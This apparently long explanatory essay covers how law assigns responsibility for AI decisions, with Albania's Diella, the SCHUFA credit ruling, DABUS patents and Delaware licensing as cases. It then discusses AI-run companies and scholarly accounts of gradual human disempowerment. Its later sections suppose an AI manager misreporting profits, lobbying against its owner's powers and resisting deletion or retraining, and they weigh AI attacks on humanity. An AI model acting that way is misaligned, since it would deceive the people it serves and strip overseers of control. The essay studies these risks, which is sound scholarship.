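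The majority also said that a technical tool such as AI cannot create, widen, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds the power stays responsible for how she uses the tool. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges also required a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might have tampered with its data. It is uncertain how much weight these remarks will carry, because the court did not examine the merits. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the clause was not a general rule. He warned that the extra findings might block later claimants.

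Suppose that Diella ranks the bids for a road and an official signs the contract with the top bidder without reading the other bids. On the court's reasoning, the official is responsible for the award and cannot blame the software. But she is in much the same position as the nominee directors who signed for hundreds of companies they did not supervise. Losing bidders can still complain to the Public Procurement Commission, as they could before Diella existed.

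Nobody seems to have had to test this so far. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) reports that the government never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. That seems right for individual tenders, although Article 2 makes Rama responsible for how the system functions. The El País article also quotes Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, as saying a year after the appointment that the project was "still in development". Officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications.

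Meanwhile, prosecutors have accused managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, faces charges. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to rig tenders, but the case shows a weakness in Rama's promise, since whoever controls the software could influence its rankings.

Rama has also retreated from the idea of tenders that no human can inspect. In November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually. This would help a losing bidder more than knowing which minister is responsible, because an appeal is of little use to someone who cannot see how the bids were ranked.

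Diella's avatar uses the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who has no say in the government. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a state-owned company. She could not have sued Diella itself. Bisha says that her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, and she wants the court to suspend the "minister".

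Scott Veitch, a legal theorist, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI systems are not legal persons, so applying legal rules to their reasoning is a category mistake, and that their power will increasingly escape the law. The Albanian judges also found that Diella had no legal personality, but concluded that a human official answers for its output. Their answer works as long as an official can refuse what the system proposes. It does less to address Veitch's other worry, that governments will build AI so deeply into their work that they cannot easily withdraw it. The judges' demand for a way to suspend the system partly addresses this, but Albania cannot show that it would work until Diella has been given tasks.

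### The lender and the credit score

In Albania, the court left responsibility with the human official. In a German case about credit scores, judges instead placed duties on the company whose software had largely determined the decision, even though a person had formally made it.

After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights it gave to each factor, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

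Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. On paper, neither SCHUFA nor the bank had made such a decision. SCHUFA had calculated a score but had not decided on any loan, and the bank could say that its decision was not based solely on automated processing.

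In their judgment of 7 December 2023 (Case C-634/21), the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, so the remaining question was whether the score itself affected the woman seriously enough. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost every case. The judges therefore held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

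The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling therefore gives the borrower rights against SCHUFA, which has the information. SCHUFA may score her for such lenders only under one of the exceptions, and she must be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human review the score.

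The bank's formal decision still determines whether the applicant gets a loan, and the bank must still follow the rules on consumer credit and discrimination. But the bank can no longer protect SCHUFA simply by having an employee approve each refusal.

The ruling left the national courts to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The judges repeated the Wiesbaden court's serious doubts about the only clause that might authorise it. The German government drafted a replacement in 2024, but the coalition collapsed before parliament passed it. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had not explained the woman's score adequately.

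A borrower's case depends on how strongly the lender relied on the score, which borrowers rarely know. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive. German courts have since awarded damages to some borrowers and rejected claims from others who could not show that any lender had relied heavily on their score.

Austria's public employment service planned to use a program that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, with advisers making the final decision. A lower court thought the advisers' role was enough to keep the program outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Two weeks after the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision because the lower court should have found out how far the program's results would guide the advisers in practice.

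The Court of Justice returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that he was entitled to a clear explanation of how the agency had used his data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell him how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

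Some newer laws depend less on finding out who really decided. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data. She does not have to prove that the score determined the outcome. British law still depends on whether a human really decided, but it now states the test more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it.

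### The inventor's oath

The US Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. In 2019 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, which he said his AI system DABUS had devised. He wrote in the space for the inventor's surname that an AI had generated the invention. An inventor must sign an oath, so Thaler signed a statement on DABUS's behalf. He then filed a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself.

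The US patent office rejected applications that named an AI system as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the appeals court for patent cases agreed, because "individual" ordinarily means a human being and the Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Inventors must also swear that they believe they are the original inventor, and no evidence showed that an AI system could hold beliefs. The judges did not decide whether inventions that people make with the help of AI can be patented.

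When Thaler lost his patent case in the UK Supreme Court in 2023, Lord Kitchin remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described his AI system, DABUS, as a highly sophisticated tool.

The US patent office has since adopted much the same description. Its November 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and databases. The office withdrew its February 2024 guidance, under which it had used the courts' test for joint inventors to decide whether a person contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. It now uses that test only when two or more humans took part. Someone working alone with AI must have *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in her mind.

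Suppose a chemist, Lena Ortiz, describes a protein to an AI system and asks for a molecule that will block it. The system proposes one, and it works when she tests it. If Ortiz supplied only the problem, it is hard to say that she had a definite idea of the molecule before the system printed its structure. A colleague who had proposed the same molecule would be the inventor, but the AI system cannot be. On a strict reading, nobody invented the molecule and nobody can patent it, which gives Ortiz's employer an obvious reason to name her as the inventor.

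The patent office is unlikely to object. Examiners presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and applicants do not routinely have to state whether they used AI. Applicants must disclose facts they know would affect whether they can get a patent, so a lawyer who knew that Ortiz had conceived nothing should say so. An examiner who never sees her exchanges with the system has little reason to ask.

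A competitor sued by the patent's owner can try to disprove what the examiner presumed by demanding Ortiz's notebooks and prompts, but he needs clear and convincing evidence to defeat the patent. An owner who has named the wrong people can usually correct the list of inventors, but no correction can save a patent that has no human inventor. Few patents will face this check, because most never reach a court.

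Ortiz's signature carries liability, since a deliberately false oath can lead to a fine or up to five years in prison, but the oath gives nobody a right of appeal. Her signature also provides a first owner, because an American patent belongs initially to the inventor, who normally signs it over to her employer. Thaler tried to supply that step with a document transferring DABUS's rights.

### Nurses and doctors in Delaware

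While Delaware officials were drafting a form of company for AI managers, the state reserved some professions for people. An Act that took effect on 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, expressly including AI agents, from holding licences as nurses, physicians or physician assistants and from using those titles, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm describes the Act as a clarification, which suggests that software probably could not have obtained a licence before.

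A company therefore cannot call its chatbot a nurse, which helps patients who might otherwise think a trained person had assessed them. But both bans concern who may hold a licence or use a title, so a doctor who let a program choose every diagnosis and signed each one would break neither.

The doctor would still be liable for the decisions she signs. A patient she harmed could sue her for negligence or complain to the state board that disciplines doctors. She could not blame the program, because the law generally treats it as an extension of its user. Chesterman compares it to a pen, because a writer is bound even by a slip of the pen. Her signature does not give the patient a right to a second decision, though he can pay another doctor for an opinion.

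Liability gives the doctor a reason to check what the program recommends, but it may also push her to agree with it. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not protect her in the same way. The participants were responding to short written scenarios, while a real jury would also hear expert witnesses.

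Some states regulate who makes the decision as well as who holds the title. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision.

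Such rules are hard to enforce if the doctor simply agrees with the software. In 2023 ProPublica reported that a program at the American insurer Cigna picked out claims that did not match the company's list of accepted tests for each illness, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews concerned payment for common, inexpensive tests that patients had already had. To find out whether a doctor really made such a decision, a regulator would need to know how long she spent on it and how often she disagreed with the program.

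## Whether formal ownership would keep people in control of AI-run wealth

A doctor who signs whatever a program recommends keeps her licence and salary. Someone who owns a company run by an AI system could likewise keep her shares and collect dividends while the system makes every decision.

Suppose Hanna Brandt owns all the shares in a freight company worth $10 million. Its AI manager earns a 20% annual return on the company's value, pays her 1% and reinvests the rest.

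| Year | Value at the start | Profit | Paid to Brandt | Reinvested | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 3.8 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 9.6 | 0.48 | 9.1 | 56.9 |
| All ten years | | 49.4 | 2.47 | 46.9 | |

After ten years the company is worth about $57 million and Brandt has received about $2.5 million. The manager has decided what to do with the other 95% of the profits.

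### Replacing the manager, forcing a payout and selling

Whether the $57 million is Brandt's in practice depends mainly on three legal powers. The first is the power to replace the manager. The sole shareholder of an ordinary company can remove the directors and appoint others who will use a different program. Her position would be less certain under the Delaware draft, which has no express rule on dismissing a working agent. She would also need the passwords to the company's accounts, records that a new manager could use, and a program capable of taking over. If every capable program is a copy of the same model, a new manager may behave just like the old one.

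Shareholders can usually force a payout only if they can replace the directors, who set dividends. A sole shareholder gets the dividend she wants because she can appoint other directors, while a minority shareholder has to persuade a court. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company made a profit of about $60 million, and Henry Ford announced that it would pay only its regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and spend the rest on expansion. That was 2% of the profit, a smaller share than Brandt receives. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a special dividend of about $19 million, though it let Ford build his new plant. Judges rarely order a dividend unless the refusal to pay amounts to fraud or bad faith.

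If Brandt took the whole profit every year, she would receive $20 million over the ten years and still own a company worth $10 million. She would have less wealth on paper than under the manager's plan, but she could spend two-thirds of it as she liked.

An owner who wants out could sell, but the price depends on the other two powers. A buyer who could replace the manager and take out the profits might pay $57 million. A buyer who could do neither would get next year's payment of about $570,000 and whatever the manager chose to pay after that. If he wanted a return of 10% a year and didn't count on the payments growing, he would offer $5.7 million, a tenth as much.

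Brandt might hold all three powers and never use them. Suppose she insisted on approving every important decision, and this cut the company's return from 20% to 8%. With the same 1% payout, the company would be worth under $20 million after ten years, $37 million less than if she had not supervised the manager. Competitors who trusted their programs would have companies almost three times as large as hers.

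### Why influence could go while titles stay

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of pressure to push people out of most decisions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They think economies and governments have served people partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because institutions have needed people's work and cooperation.

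A shopper can buy coffee because thousands of people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and she has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of output. Governments have also depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue partly show what happens when governments need people less. Rulers who do not depend on taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

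If AI systems did most of the work, institutions could stop needing people while keeping all their official positions. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep considerable wealth at this stage, including by owning capital, while their share of economic decisions shrank. They call this relative disempowerment, and Brandt has reached it even though she gets richer every year.

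In a worse outcome, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could not reliably meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop supplying goods that only people use. Brandt's dividend grows by 19% a year, but that would not protect her if food and electricity prices rose faster.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power buys political influence, as the tobacco industry's long campaign showed, so a loss of control in one area spreads to others. This could make it harder for voters to stop the loss by passing laws. Brandt's manager could spend $1 million of the $47 million in profit it reinvests on lobbying for a law that made payouts harder to force, and the money would legally come from a company she owns. The Texas law that lets companies bar small shareholders from suing on the company's behalf took no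 shares from anyone, but it made small holdings less useful.

Their evidence is mostly historical analogy. Nobody has seen an economy that can do without human labour, and they acknowledge that its role is hard to notice because it has never been absent. Oil states are the nearest comparison, but they vary a good deal. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

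The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several similar accounts. If progress stopped while freight companies still needed human drivers and customers, both Brandt and her employees would keep some leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require a sudden leap in ability, since many small improvements would have the same effect.

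They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The strict settlement kept their estates in the family but could not stop land from becoming less important. The example fits someone whose savings are in a house better than it fits Brandt, who owns part of the growing economy. But an AI-run company that paid its owner nothing would still outgrow hers.

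People can hand work to AI without losing control for good. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment begins only when people have no realistic way left to regain influence, including by changing the arrangements that govern AI. This standard applies the power to take back to a whole society. By that standard, Brandt could neglect her company for years without losing control of it, as long as she, or judges and legislators acting for her, could still change what its manager does.

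### Hanson's comparison with retiring abroad

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry more about whether robots obey the law than about whether robots share their values. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. A retired person has few skills to offer, so she mostly cares whether the inhabitants will respect her property.

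Hanson considers it important that robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. His reasoning seems to be that robots who relied on property law in their own dealings would have a reason not to weaken it by robbing humans. People could then live on their "retirement income" in a very rich world, where it would buy "a comfortable if not central place".

Hanson accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment when he writes "if not central". But he thinks an owner could keep her income long after losing her influence, while they think the income depends on influence, because someone must keep enforcing the law that protects it.

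Shared law has not always protected unpopular owners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of its victims and often pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. The confiscations continued even though they made foreign traders reluctant to do business with the Portuguese and hurt the country's commerce. Although everyone with property had an interest in secure ownership, the king and nobles could do little to protect the merchants. Hanson's retired person would be in a similar position if the inhabitants decided that their property law no longer covered foreigners.

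### Giving AI systems property of their own

Hanson's argument depends on AI systems having a reason to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein, who also co-wrote the A-corp article, try to supply one. They think AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. They support this with a simple game between humanity and an AI system whose goals differ from ours.

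In the game each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have preferred. Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes people and AI systems towards this result. The law lets a company delete or retrain an AI system whenever it likes, so a capable system with other goals has little to lose by resisting.

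Contracts add a third choice, trade. People might give an AI system some computing power to use as it wishes in return for a vaccine. A court can enforce a small sale like this. A promise never to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. Each trade earns each side 3 points and can be repeated, whereas an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking.

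Salib and Goldstein call these numbers schematic, but it matters that they value a point earned in the distant future the same as a point earned now. They say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to no more than 5,000 points. An AI system that trades several times a day could easily have a smaller discount per trade than that, but one that trades once a month would have to be very patient.

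Trade also does not remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to, since peace and war are both stable outcomes even with trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that granting AI systems rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

All of this requires people to have something AI systems would pay for. Once AI is better than people at every task, the argument depends on *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

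Trade protects people only if they do not use up whatever the AI system is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that trade would not protect people from an AI system powerful enough to attack with almost no loss to itself. They think such a system would have to be very powerful, partly because people facing defeat could destroy the resources it wanted.

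Brandt's power to replace the manager makes her ownership real, but on Salib and Goldstein's account, an owner's unrestricted power over an AI system also gives the system a reason to fight. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who disliked how an AI manager spent the company's assets might take them all as dividends and close the company. They suggest she might instead pay the manager a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals.

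If Brandt let the manager keep 2% of the company's value each year, the company would be worth about $48 million after ten years instead of $57 million, and the manager would have received about $4.5 million, twice what she had received. The manager would then have something to lose by breaking the law. But it would own the money outright, and she would have no right to take it back. If it saved while she spent, its wealth could eventually exceed hers.

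Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by denying AI systems some rights that people have. An AI system would have no general right to privacy, or to improve or copy itself without supervision, and the law could stop recognising its property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. The lack of privacy would also help Brandt check her manager's accounts. These limits need a government able to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to weaken.

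### Who would tax the profits

In Part IV.C of the A-corp article, Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that AI-run companies would speed up the loss of human control by asking "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, the profits from automating work may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments can at least find and tax a registered company with known owners. Taxes may also distort an AI system's behaviour less than a person's, because the AI may have no clear preference for leisure. Governments could give the revenue to people who lose their jobs or use it to pay everyone a basic income.

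Voters would also keep their political rights. They could use them to ban AI from critical sectors, let companies grow only once they had a good safety record, or require developers to train their systems in different ways so that the systems did not all share the same goals.

Suppose the state taxes the profits of Brandt's company at 25% and the manager still pays her 1% of its value each year. After ten years the company is worth about $37 million, the state has collected $9.7 million, and Brandt has received $1.9 million. If other owners and workers are in the same position, the tax office has far more influence over how people live than their own shares or jobs do.

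Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution in general, arguing that taxing AI companies and paying citizens moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If it taxed AI companies instead and handed out the money, it would depend on citizens much less, and they would depend on it much more.

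Alaska shows how weak a claim to such payments can be. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and a statute sets the formula. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Three current and former legislators sued, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the dividend depends on a yearly appropriation, so residents have no right to the amount in the formula. Residents could still vote the governor out, and in 2018 they elected one who had promised larger dividends, but legislators did not approve the amounts he wanted.

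The reply by Arbel and colleagues answers the claim that A-corps would make matters worse than leaving the profits with a few developers. It is a weaker answer to the underlying worry, because it assumes that voters can still make a government act. The state also cannot tax as heavily as it likes. Salib and Goldstein point out that extreme taxes on AI systems would destroy the gains from trade that are supposed to give those systems a reason to keep the peace.

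### Comparisons with trusts, shareholders and the Crown

The history of trusts supports Hanson. For centuries, people who knew nothing about business have lived on property that someone else managed. Daniel Vautier could demand his stock at 21 although he had done nothing to earn it. If an AI system managed Brandt's company under a bare trust, she could take the whole $57 million on request.

But Chancery protected beneficiaries because it could imprison a trustee who disobeyed, and did not depend on trustees for its income or staff. A court cannot imprison a program, but it can order a bank to freeze the company's money or the firm hosting the program to shut it down. Those orders work only if people or reliable systems at those firms carry them out. The comparison is weakest in the future Kulveit and colleagues fear, where AI systems also do the court's work and AI-run companies pay for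 it.

Shareholders are a closer match, since they already leave decisions to managers whose interests differ from theirs, and many have profited from doing so. Brandt owns all her company's shares and does not need to organise thousands of strangers, so in this respect she is much stronger than the Pennsylvania Railroad's scattered owners were.

In another respect, Brandt is weaker. A human board relies on accountants, lawyers and junior managers, any of whom may report a fraud or refuse to take part in it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and officials. An AI-run freight company might have no employee who could tell Brandt that the manager had earned 25% and reported 20%. Over ten years the missing profits would total at least $12 million, five times what she received.

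The Crown Estate is the most direct support for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. This large property business legally belongs to the King while he reigns. George III gave up its income in 1760 in return for an annual payment. Commissioners now run it and the profits go to the Treasury. The King received a grant of £132 million for 2025–26 under a formula based on 12% of those profits, and two ministers and a palace official review the percentage. He lives very comfortably but does not control the estate. He cannot sell it or take a larger share of the profits, and he appoints its commissioners only on advice.

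The comparison fails because of who gained the power. British monarchs lost it to ministers whom Parliament and voters could remove, so millions of people gained influence. If AI managers took over from owners, the managers would answer to no electorate. William IV's failure to govern without the Commons was good for anyone who wanted representative government. If Brandt dismissed her manager and found that no other program or person could run the company, nobody else would be freer as a result.

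Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam shows that a power can still work after long disuse, but only with other people's help. Kerr had the help of Fraser, the Senate and government officials. To dismiss her manager, Brandt would need her bank to cut off the manager's access to the accounts, the hosting company to stop the program, and a replacement ready to run the trucks the next morning.
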